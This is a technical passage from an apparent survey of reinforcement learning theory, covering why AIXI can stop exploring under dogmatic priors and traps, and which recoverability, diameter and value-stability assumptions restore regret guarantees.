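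The construction starts with an ordinary mixture $\xi$ over all of AIXI's environments and a computable policy $\pi$, which may be a very bad one. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ predicts them for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent takes any other action, every reward is 0 from then on. They then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

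This is still a universal prior because every environment in the class keeps a positive weight, but $\nu_\pi$ starts with $1/\varepsilon$ times as much weight as $\xi$.

Experience can't correct this prejudice while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\nu_\pi$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it observes. By Bayes' rule, their weights therefore stay at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu_\pi$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$, however many steps the agent takes.

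Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and that $\pi$ always pulls a lever that pays 0.1. In the true environment there is a second lever that pays 1, and neither lever has any lasting effect. Suppose also that $\xi$ already predicts the rewards of $\pi$ correctly. The agent compares the two options as follows:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of following $\pi$ | Highest possible value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
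| $\nu_\pi$ | 0.9901 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $\xi$ | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1 | 0.0099 |

Following $\pi$ looks to the agent at least ten times as good as deviating, so it keeps pulling the worse lever and loses 0.9 per step forever. A single pull of the other lever would refute $\nu_\pi$, since $\nu_\pi$ gives probability 0 to any positive reward after a deviation, but the agent never tries it because it expects the pull to be fatal.

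In general, AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever the expected value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$. It can deviate from $\pi$ only if this value becomes so low that it has little reward to lose. In the example, the value would have to fall below 0.0099.

#### What the imagined trap contributes

An agent can also be too pessimistic about a lever without believing in hell. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9901 to the hypothesis that the second lever pays nothing and a weight of 0.0099 to the hypothesis that it pays 1, and knows that it can always return to the first lever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a test is then worth

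$$0.0099 \times 1 + 0.9901 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 \approx 0.108$$

This is more than 0.1, so the agent makes the test and discovers the better lever. If a failed test loses only one step's reward, the agent needs to give the possibility of a better lever a weight of only about 0.0011 to justify testing. If the agent believes that a failed test leads to hell, the weight has to exceed 0.1. Belief in a trap therefore isn't strictly necessary for this kind of failure, but with it, a much weaker prejudice is enough.

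Leike and Hutter give several examples of what a dogmatic prior can do. In a Markov decision process, it can keep AIXI in any loop with a nonzero expected reward. In sequence prediction, it can make AIXI get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if its horizon is a single step. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is too hedonistic for a threat of hell to deter it. This fits the condition on $\pi$'s value, because with a one-step horizon a wrong guess is worth only that step's reward of 0. Once $\xi$ predicts the error, the value of $\pi$ is below $\varepsilon$ and the agent can deviate from $\pi$.

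#### Can one rule out bad priors?

Leike and Hutter say we should regard the computers behind these priors as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They consider requiring that the chosen computer and some reference computer can each simulate the other with a short program. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic computer needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. For the ordinary computer to simulate the dogmatic one, the program has to include a description of $\pi$, so the requirement could exclude dogmas about complicated policies. It would be less effective against a dogma such as "do nothing", which takes very few bits to describe. Leike and Hutter themselves object that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the reference computer.

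*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* also constructs a bad prior that involves no trap, the "indifference prior". It applies to an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. The universal Turing machine that defines the prior reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key and uses that key to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all keys, every sequence of actions leads to the same predictions, so every policy is optimal under this prior and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

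Leike adds a "Gödel prior" for AIXI$tl$, a computable variant of AIXI that runs only programs proven never to overstate their own value. The computer that defines this prior would make programs overstate their value if it ever found a contradiction in arithmetic. It never finds one if arithmetic is consistent, but the proof system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't certify any program and AIXI$tl$ has none to run.

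### Proofs that use real traps

Before 2015, the best-known results in AIXI's favour were that it is Pareto optimal and that it has the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that neither result is much evidence that AIXI is a good agent. Both of their arguments use environments in which an agent ends up permanently in heaven (maximum reward forever) or hell (minimum reward forever).

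#### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

In a two-armed bandit where one lever gives 1 and the other gives 0, always pulling the good lever has value 1 and always pulling the bad lever has value 0. But the class also contains an environment in which pulling the bandit's bad lever at step 1 leads to heaven and pulling its good lever leads to hell. The values are reversed there, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment.

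The general proof works the same way. If policy $\tilde\pi$ beats policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that replays this history and then sends the agent to heaven if it takes the action $\pi$ takes and to hell otherwise. Policy $\pi$ therefore beats $\tilde\pi$ in this environment. The construction works for any such pair of policies, so no policy dominates another.

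The trap simplifies the proof, but the result doesn't depend on it. The buddy environment can be changed so that only the next reward depends on the action and every later reward is 0. The policy $\pi$ still does strictly better than $\tilde\pi$ there, provided that the next reward has some discount weight. At step 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$, its advantage is 0.01 instead of 1, but Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the size of an advantage. The result does require a class large enough to contain such an environment for every disagreement between two policies.

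#### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is the average of a policy's value over all the environments in a class, weighted by a prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\epsilon) = V^{\pi}_{\xi}(\epsilon)$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for the empty history, so the measure counts all rewards from the start. AIXI gets the highest score by construction if it and the measure use the same prior.

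Let $a_1$ be AIXI's first action under the prior $\xi$. Leike and Hutter take an environment in which $a_1$ leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. They mix it with $\xi$, giving the environment a weight of, for example, 0.999 and $\xi$ a weight of 0.001. Under this new mixture, AIXI with prior $\xi$ scores at most 0.001, and every policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

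An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score close to the minimum on the original measure, by imitating a policy that does. If the measure's prior can be chosen freely, every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score.

Here too, a longer construction without a trap gives almost the same result. AIXI's first 459 actions in response to every possible history fit into a finite table, although no program can work out the table's entries. A computable environment can therefore contain this table, give a reward of 0 for AIXI's action and 1 for any other during the first 459 steps, and give a reward of 1 for every action afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, AIXI's value in this environment is at most 0.01, while an agent that always acts differently has a value of 1. Unlike a fatal first move, which gives the result for any discount function,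 a table of fixed length no longer does so for more patient agents.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because what counts as intelligent depends on the choice of computer.

### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem seems to conflict with Orseau's negative result. It gives a condition under which a Bayesian agent's value converges to the optimal value. Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because Hutter's statement of it isn't very explicit about which histories it refers to.

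The condition requires a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that $\pi_t$, if it takes over at step $t$, is nearly optimal from then on in every environment of the class. The gap has to go to zero in each environment as $t$ grows. If such a sequence exists, then for any history $h$ of $t-1$ steps,

$$w(\mu \mid h)\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\mu}(h) - V^{\mathrm{Bayes}}_{\mu}(h)\bigr) \;\leq\; \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h)\,\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}(h) - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}(h)\bigr)$$

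The left side is the Bayesian agent's gap in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's current weight. This product can't exceed the agent's average gap over all environments. The agent maximises average value, so its average gap can't exceed the average gap of $\pi_t$, which is the right side. For example, if $\pi_t$ has an average gap of 0.001 and the true environment has a weight of 0.2, the Bayesian agent's gap is at most 0.005. With probability 1 the weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero, so the agent's gap goes to zero.

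#### Whose history?

The theorem applies to any history that satisfies the condition, but a policy that explores thoroughly may satisfy it only on histories that it produced itself. In that case, the theorem shows only that a Bayesian agent would act well if it took over from this explorer. For example, the late lever starts giving rewards at step 200. If an explorer tried it at step 300 and then handed over to the Bayesian agent, the agent would keep pulling it. On its own history, the agent stops testing the lever at step 100 and never discovers the rewards. The theorem does not apply to that history unless some $\pi_t$ can make up for the missing exploration.

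In the class of all computable environments, no sequence of policies can do this. Suppose a closed door leads to heaven in $\nu_+$ and to hell in $\nu_-$. While the door is closed, the history doesn't help a policy tell the two environments apart. No matter when the policy opens the door, its optimality gaps in the two environments add up to 1/2, so it can't be nearly optimal in both.

Obstacles remain even without traps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fresh test of the late lever lowers value by 0.05 if it fails, however old the agent is. A policy that tests promptly therefore keeps a gap of 0.05 in the environment where the lever never gives a reward. Without a test, it would keep a much larger gap in the environments where the lever already gives one.

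#### Why ergodicity and a growing horizon help

Hutter used the theorem to show that Bayesian agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic MDPs with finitely many states if their effective horizon grows without limit. In such an MDP, an agent can explore all of it to a given accuracy in a fixed number of steps, wherever it starts. So $\pi_t$ can ignore the history, explore from scratch and then exploit what it has found. This also works on the Bayesian agent's own history, because nothing earlier can have made part of the MDP unreachable.

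If exploring takes 10,000 steps and the discount function is $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, exploration that starts at step one million takes up just under 1% of the remaining discount weight, and less if it starts later. The value lost by exploring everything again therefore goes to zero. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same 10,000 steps carry almost all the remaining weight whenever they start, so a policy that begins by exploring may have almost no value.

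The growing horizon also makes the late lever worth testing again. Under the same discount function, suppose the agent's last test failed at step 100 and it considers another at step 1,000. The chance that the lever has started giving reward by then is about 0.9%, which adds about 0.0044 to the expected value of testing, while a failed test loses only about 0.0005. So an optimal agent must eventually test again, and the same is true after each later failure. Orseau's theorem still applies to an agent with this discount function in the class of all computable environments, because the detours in his proof lengthen with the horizon.

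Leike notes that a Bayesian agent with a bounded horizon can fail even in ergodic MDPs, because a dogmatic prior can lock it into a bad policy. An ergodic MDP contains no hell, but it can contain a region without reward that takes 1,000 steps to leave. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards that far off are discounted to almost nothing. A prior that falsely predicts such a region after every deviation from the bad policy therefore deters the agent almost as strongly as a prior that predicts hell.

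### Failure to learn or reasonable caution?

Leike and Hutter treat halted exploration as a defect. They argue that because a Bayesian agent discounts the future, it has to start exploiting before it has learned much about its environment. It relies on its prior at first, and then doesn't explore enough to correct the prior's biases. They say extra exploration, as in BayesExp, can alleviate this, but admit that such an agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

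Cohen and colleagues view AIXI more favourably. An agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated, so they say it "seems like reasonable behavior" when AIXI decides that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

Their own example doesn't fit this reading well, because the late lever carries no danger. If the lever starts giving reward at step 200, the agent that stopped testing it at step 100 has missed 499,900 units of reward after a million steps. Testing once every 1,000 steps would have lost at most 500 units in that time, even if the lever had never given any reward. The agent stops testing because each test gives up half a unit of reward now and, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent hardly values rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead.

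The defence is much stronger at the closed door. If the agent gives hell a weight of 0.99, it stays outside because opening the door has a far lower expected value. It can't regularly test what is behind the door, since it may be unable to leave after the first test.

But an agent with a dogmatic prior makes the same calculation, giving hell a weight of 0.99 and avoiding the action that might lead there. Neither agent has seen what happens after the action it avoids, so we can't tell them apart by how they reason. If one is prudent and the other is stuck, it must be because the prudent agent's prior is better founded. Orseau's theorem can't show which prior is better founded, since it holds for every prior.

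*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which AIXI settles the trade-off between exploration and exploitation automatically and "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. This is true in some cases, but AIXI stops exploring whenever it expects exploration to lose more reward than the information would gain, and that can happen while it is still very uncertain. For example, the agent that gives heaven a weight of 0.4 and hell a weight of 0.6 stays outside without knowing which lies behind the door. The paper does correctly describe AIXI's optimality as the highest expected reward on average under its prior, not in every environment.

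### Has recent work changed the picture?

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts. They note that if the hypothesis class includes the true combination of agent and environment, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even without assuming ergodicity. But in Orseau's proof, AIXI's predictions about its own policy also converge to the truth, and it still stops exploring. Accurate prediction of this kind is therefore not enough on its own to keep an agent exploring.

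Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced a related agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It predicts the value of each action assuming that it will continue to behave as it expects itself to, and picks the action with the highest predicted value. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) claims that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, and that it therefore achieves optimal returns in a wide class of "self-optimizing" environments. The paper also claims that AIXI can in theory match or surpass any other policy in all computable environments, given enough time. Orseau's theorem contradicts this if the claim applies to each environment separately. Even if Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, it would also stop exploring as AIXI does. The class of all computable environments doesn't satisfy the condition of the self-optimizing theorem.

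The claim about Self-AIXI is in doubt. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) follows a 2025 critique by Wyeth in saying that Catt and colleagues relied on unjustified assumptions when they tried to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal. It proposes fixing this with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\tau$. The modified agent is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that its gap from the optimal value eventually falls within a small bound that depends on $\tau$, but need not go to zero.

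Shrinking $\tau$ over time may not remove the remaining gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ can miss effects that become visible more and more rarely. If an effect shows only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of explorations at those steps is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, even if the agent runs forever.

A constant rate of exploration avoids this problem but exposes the agent to traps. With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, the modified agent opens the closed door with probability at least 0.005 on every step. After 1,000 steps, it has at most a 0.7% chance of still being outside. The new result therefore restores the guarantee by adding the exploration that AIXI lacks, and does not change the earlier negative results about AIXI itself.

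| Result | What it establishes | Role of traps |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau's theorem | In some environment, AIXI stops exploring and stays 1/2 below the optimal value | None |
| Indifference prior | With a finite lifetime, some prior makes every policy optimal | None |
| Gödel prior | For some computer, AIXI$tl$ has no program it can run | None |
| Dogmatic prior | AIXI follows any computable policy with a predicted value above $\varepsilon$ | Believed trap; the true environment need not contain one |
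| Trivial Pareto optimality | Every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments | Real trap in the proof, but one lost reward is enough |
| Prior-dependence of Legg-Hutter intelligence | AIXI can score close to 0 if the measure uses another prior | Real trap in the proof, but a long enough run of lost rewards has almost the same effect |
| Limits of the self-optimizing theorem | Its condition fails for the class of all computable environments | Real traps are one obstacle; with a bounded horizon, the cost of repeated exploration is another |

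## What assumption about recovery restores a guarantee?

An agent can achieve low regret if the effects of its mistakes fade. Researchers have stated this idea as several assumptions about the environment, and the recoverability condition of Leike and colleagues fits the general model best. In a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret if its discount function is well behaved.

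### The recoverability condition

An environment $\nu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$ is the optimal policy for $\nu$. The condition compares two agents that both act optimally from step $t$ on, which is why both terms contain the optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}$. Before step $t$, one agent also acts optimally, while the other behaves as badly as possible. The gap between their values from step $t$ on must vanish as $t$ grows.

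In the heaven-or-hell pair, the optimal value from step 2 on is 1 after the right first move and 0 after the wrong one. The gap stays at 1, so neither environment is recoverable. On the farm where each "burn" permanently cuts the yield by a tenth, burning at every step drives the optimal value towards 0, while never burning keeps it at 1, so recoverability rules out gradual as well as sudden ruin.

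An environment can be recoverable and still be bad for the agent, because "recoverable" means only that in the long run the agent's past makes no difference to how much reward it can still get. For example, suppose the robot's only battery dies at step 1,000 whatever the robot does, and every later reward is 0. From then on the optimal value is 0 after every possible past, so the gap is 0 and the environment is recoverable.

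The absolute value in the formula matters because "optimal" past actions can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent's first action is either "grab", which gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0.5 per step afterwards, or "invest", which gives nothing immediately and 0.6 per step afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, grabbing has value $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ and investing has value $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, so the optimal policy grabs. But regret is undiscounted, and after 10,000 steps investing has given about 999 more reward in total. Even an agent that knows the environment perfectly has linear regret here, because it is short-sighted and can't reverse its choice.

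*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) calls recoverability necessary because of cases like this. It is necessary in the sense that the theorem can fail without it, but low regret doesn't always require it. A class with only one of the two heaven-or-hell environments is learnable, even though that environment isn't recoverable.

### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

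The theorem of Leike and colleagues concerns an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean and a true environment that is recoverable. The agent's regret is then sublinear if the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every step has some weight: $\gamma_t > 0$ for all $t$.
- The weights never increase from one step to the next.
- The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$, for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

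The proof compares the agent with $\pi_m$, the policy that collects the most expected reward in the first $m$ steps. Late in the run, recoverability makes the optimal value from the agent's position nearly equal to that from $\pi_m$'s position. Asymptotic optimality makes the agent's value nearly equal to the optimal value from its position. So from some step $t_0$ on, $\pi_m$'s expected value exceeds the agent's by less than $\varepsilon$.

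This is a statement about discounted value, and regret is undiscounted. To get from one to the other, the proof adds up the value differences at steps $t_0$ to $m$ with weights that make the discounting cancel, so that each reward counts exactly once. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference at step $t_0$ gets weight 100 and every later one gets weight 1. In general, calculating these weights requires dividing by $\gamma_t$, which is why $\gamma_t$ must not be 0, and the weights are non-negative only if the discount function never increases. The result is

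$$R_m \;\leq\; t_0 + \varepsilon\,(m - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon)$$

The agent may lose all the reward available before $t_0$, which gives the first term. After that it loses at most about $\varepsilon$ per step, which gives the second. The third term arises because the values near step $m$ include rewards after $m$, and the agent may have given up some reward before $m$ to get more later.

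Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t_0 = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so that the horizon is 459 steps. After a million steps the bound is about 20,400, or 0.0204 per step, and after 100 million steps it is about 0.0101 per step. Since the argument works for every $\varepsilon$, the average loss goes to zero. But the theorem gives no rate of convergence, because $t_0$ depends on the agent and the environment, and nobody can say in advance how large it is.

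#### What happens without the conditions on discounting

A two-armed bandit shows how the theorem fails. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always 0. Past pulls have no effect, so the bandit is recoverable under any discount function.

- Suppose even-numbered steps have weight 0. An agent that pulls the bad lever at every even step has the optimal value throughout, because it doesn't care about those steps. Its regret is $m/2$.
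- Suppose the weight is $0.99^t$ at odd steps and only $0.99^t/t$ at even steps, so that it is always positive but jumps up and down. The same behaviour now costs the agent about a millionth of its value at step one million, and less later. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its regret is still $m/2$.
- Suppose $\gamma_k = 1/(k(\ln k)^2)$ from step 2 on. The weight ahead at step $t$ is about $1/\ln t$, and the horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about $t^{100}$ steps. An agent this far-sighted hardly notices a bad stretch as long as its whole life so far. From step $T$ to step $2T$ it would sacrifice about 5% of its value at $T = 10^6$ and 0.3% at $T = 10^{100}$. If it pulls the bad lever during such a stretch at $T = 10^2, 10^4, 10^8, 10^{16}$ and so on, its gap goes to zero. But at the end of each stretch it has lost at least half of all the reward it could have had.

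The third condition also excludes horizons that grow in proportion to $t$, as with $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. Leike explains that the agent might otherwise spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring, and do so infinitely often. This exclusion seems stricter than necessary, because an agent that is certain to explore that much isn't optimal in mean, and if the probability of exploring that much goes to zero, so does its effect on expected regret per step.

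A small change to the proof covers this discount function. Let $\pi_m$ act optimally after step $m$. By recoverability, the agent can't be much better off than $\pi_m$ after $m$, so it can't have given up much reward before $m$ in exchange for later gains. The regret is at most $t_0 + 3\varepsilon m$, which is still sublinear. However, because regret is an expectation, the average loss in a single run can be high repeatedly.

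#### The converse is false

Sublinear regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality in mean. A bandit player who pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 21 after about a million steps, but isn't asymptotically optimal in mean under geometric discounting.

#### Which agents benefit

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class. Only the true environment has to be recoverable; the others may contain traps. The agent doesn't need to know that the true environment is recoverable. This makes the result more general than most guarantees of its kind, but it also means the agent will keep exploring when the true environment contains a trap.

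AIXI has no such guarantee, because it fails to be asymptotically optimal even in some recoverable environments. The guarantee requires both a recoverable environment and an agent that explores enough to learn what rewards are available there.

### Why the horizon has to grow

Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as on the environment. Suppose bad earlier actions can leave the agent ten steps away from a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, with no reward on the way. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, those ten steps carry $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, of the remaining discount weight. This share is the same at step 100 and at step one billion, so the gap in value never vanishes.

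Leike and colleagues conclude that geometric discounting makes recoverability a very strong assumption, since the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster over time. They say that communicating environments (which they call weakly communicating) aren't recoverable with this discounting. This doesn't hold for cases like the bandit, where the agent has nothing to recover from, but it does hold wherever the agent needs time to get back to a good place.

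They suggest the discount function $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead. The weight ahead at step $t$ is then about $2e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, and solving for the horizon gives

$$H_t(\varepsilon) \approx 2\sqrt{t}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln \varepsilon)^2$$

(The published formula lacks the factor 2, which makes no difference to the argument.) For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 steps at step one million. It grows without limit, but it takes up a smaller and smaller share of the time elapsed. The same ten-step detour costs less and less:

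| Step | Value lost, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value lost, $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.6% | 0.50% |
| 100,000,000 | 9.6% | 0.05% |

Leike and colleagues note that every finite-state environment of this communicating kind is recoverable if the horizon grows without limit, even if the agent can't fully observe the state.

The difference affects what a fully informed agent does. Suppose the agent starts in a room that gives a reward of 0.95 per step, and reaching the room that gives 1 per step takes ten steps with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, less than the 0.95 from staying, so the optimal policy stays forever. This policy is asymptotically optimal, but after a million steps its regret is 49,990 and still growing. With the other discount function, the optimal policy leaves shortly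 before step 10,000, and its regret stops growing at about 500.

This also limits which agents can use the theorem. Inq, the agent with the strongest optimality guarantee, needs a bounded horizon, and under a bounded horizon detours of a fixed length can keep losing the agent a fixed share of value. Its guarantee therefore yields sublinear regret only in environments where the agent's position soon stops mattering, such as bandits. Thompson sampling works with any horizon, so it can be combined with a discount function that makes ordinary detours negligible.

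### Finite diameter

Researchers have stronger results, with explicit rates, for finite MDPs. Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer analysed the UCRL2 algorithm in 2010. It keeps a set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with its observations, picks the one that allows the highest reward, and follows the optimal policy for it. The agent then either does well or learns something about its environment.

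*Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists two regret bounds for an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$ after $T$ steps. With probability $1-\delta$, UCRL2's regret is at most on the order of $DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$. UCRL-V, from *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019), closes the gap between these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

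The lower bound shows how the price of learning rises as recovery gets slower. Take 20 states, 4 actions and a million steps, and ignore constants:

| Diameter | $\sqrt{DSAT}$ | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 283,000 | 0.28 |
| 12,500 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

At a diameter of 12,500, the expression equals the total reward available. At larger diameters it can't be a lower bound for runs of this length, because no agent can lose more than that total. If the diameter is infinite, neither bound is informative for a run of any length.

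*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that an MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating, so assuming a finite diameter rules out every trap. It also rules out many harmless irreversible changes, because the agent must be able to return to every state exactly as it was, including the state in which the robot's gears were new and the table had no scratch. Almost no physical system literally meets this condition. A designer can make it roughly true by describing the world coarsely enough that a scratched table and a clean one count as the same state, but this works only as long as no ignored difference ever affects the reward.

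Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee can be uninformative for a long time. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a version of the upper bound with an explicit constant, $34DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$. For the ring of four rooms with two actions, a diameter of 3 and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound exceeds $T$ until the agent has taken about six million steps.

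### States the agent can never reach

UCRL2 can also fail in an MDP without traps if the state space includes states that the agent can't reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) points out that designers often include such states. In the mountain car problem, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, designers usually allow every combination of position and velocity. But the car can't be moving right at the left edge, because it would have had to come from beyond the edge. An optimistic algorithm assigns the highest possible reward to any state it has never visited, so it keeps trying to reach the unreachable states and has linear regret.

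TUCRL eventually stops trying to reach states it has never visited. If it has tried an action in some state more than $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without reaching an unvisited state, it treats that action as unable to reach one from there. With $SA = 100$, the threshold is 100 tries at step one million and 1,000 tries at step 100 million. Because the threshold keeps rising, the agent later reconsiders transitions that it ruled out too early. The regret grows with the square root of $T$ and depends on the diameter of the part of the MDP in which the agent can move around, rather than the diameter of the whole MDP.

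The guarantee excludes traps, despite the abstract's claim of efficient learning "in any finite Markov Decision Process". It requires the agent to start in a state it can return to from every state it can reach. A robot at the top of a cliff doesn't meet this condition, and neither does an agent at the start of the heaven-or-hell pair. "Non-communicating" here refers to states the agent can't reach, rather than traps it can't leave.

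Unreachable states still slow learning. In communicating MDPs, regret can eventually grow logarithmically with time. Fruit and colleagues prove that in weakly communicating MDPs, an algorithm can achieve this growth rate only after a period of linear regret whose length is exponential in the MDP's parameters.

Other algorithms handle unreachable states by using prior knowledge of the largest total advantage that an optimal agent can gain, over an unlimited future, by starting in one state instead of another. This quantity is finite in a communicating MDP but infinite when there is a trap, because the disadvantage of starting in the trap accumulates forever. Fruit and colleagues doubt that designers will find it easier to know this number than to remove the unreachable states by hand.

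### Resets

Many experiments satisfy the starting-place condition because someone resets the agent to the start. Fruit and colleagues mention Atari games, mountain car and cart pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A reset limits the damage from any mistake to one episode.

Suppose the heaven-or-hell choice comes back every 100 steps, with the same action leading to heaven each time. An agent that goes to hell in the first episode loses 100 units of reward, then takes the other action from then on and loses nothing more. This environment is communicating, and it is recoverable under the discount function $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, because an agent in a bad episode loses only about 5% of the remaining value at step one million and less later. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ it isn't recoverable, because an agent that makes a wrong move at the start of any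 episode loses 63% of the remaining value.

Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort. On a real machine, someone has to carry the robot back, recharge it and repair what it broke. This may be practical for a robot arm that sorts parts in a cage. Resetting the machine doesn't help if the damage is outside it, such as an injury to a patient, or if the reset itself wears something out. A reset restores the guarantee only if it restores everything that affects later rewards.

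### Catching up without returning

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, argue that an agent only needs to get back to a high level of reward from whatever state it is in, rather than return to earlier states. They measure success by long-run average reward, without discounting, and allow each percept to depend on the whole past.

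One such assumption is value-stability. Agent A acts badly for $k$ steps and then learns what the environment is, while agent B acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can earn as much reward as B from then on, except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with $k$ as $k$ grows. For every countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible average reward in each of them.

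The policy picks the first environment in a list that fits its history and collects nearly the reward that this environment predicts. It then tries the next environment that predicts more. If that reward doesn't materialize, the policy drops the new environment and goes back to collecting reward as before. The agent keeps trying environments in this way forever, and the condition keeps the reward lost in each attempt small relative to the time already passed.

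Ryabko and Hutter define "recoverable" more loosely than Leike and colleagues do. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite past, some policy can still reach the best long-run average reward (more precisely, its upper limit), however long that takes. This condition isn't enough for the full guarantee. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in a room, and that leaving at step $k$ means $k$ steps without reward. Each departure loses only a finite amount of reward, so the environment is recoverable in this sense. But an agent that leaves at step one million to check for something better has an average reward of at most 1/2 when it returns. If it keeps checking, its average keeps dropping to 1/2 or lower. Ryabko and Hutter prove only that some policy comes arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often.

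If leaving at step $t$ loses only $\sqrt{t}$ steps, the environment is value-stable, since leaving at step one million loses 1,000 steps, or 0.1% of the time so far. Yet this environment isn't recoverable in Leike's sense under the discount function $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, because the horizon also grows like $\sqrt{t}$ and the agent loses about 39% of the remaining value each time it leaves, however late. It would be recoverable under a discount function with a longer horizon, such as $1/(t(t+1))$. Value-stability doesn't depend on a discount function in this way.

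| Environment | Finite diameter | Recoverable, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Recoverable, $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | Value-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two rooms, ten steps apart | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heaven or hell, reset every 100 steps | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving at step $k$ costs $\sqrt{k}$ steps | No | No | No | Yes |
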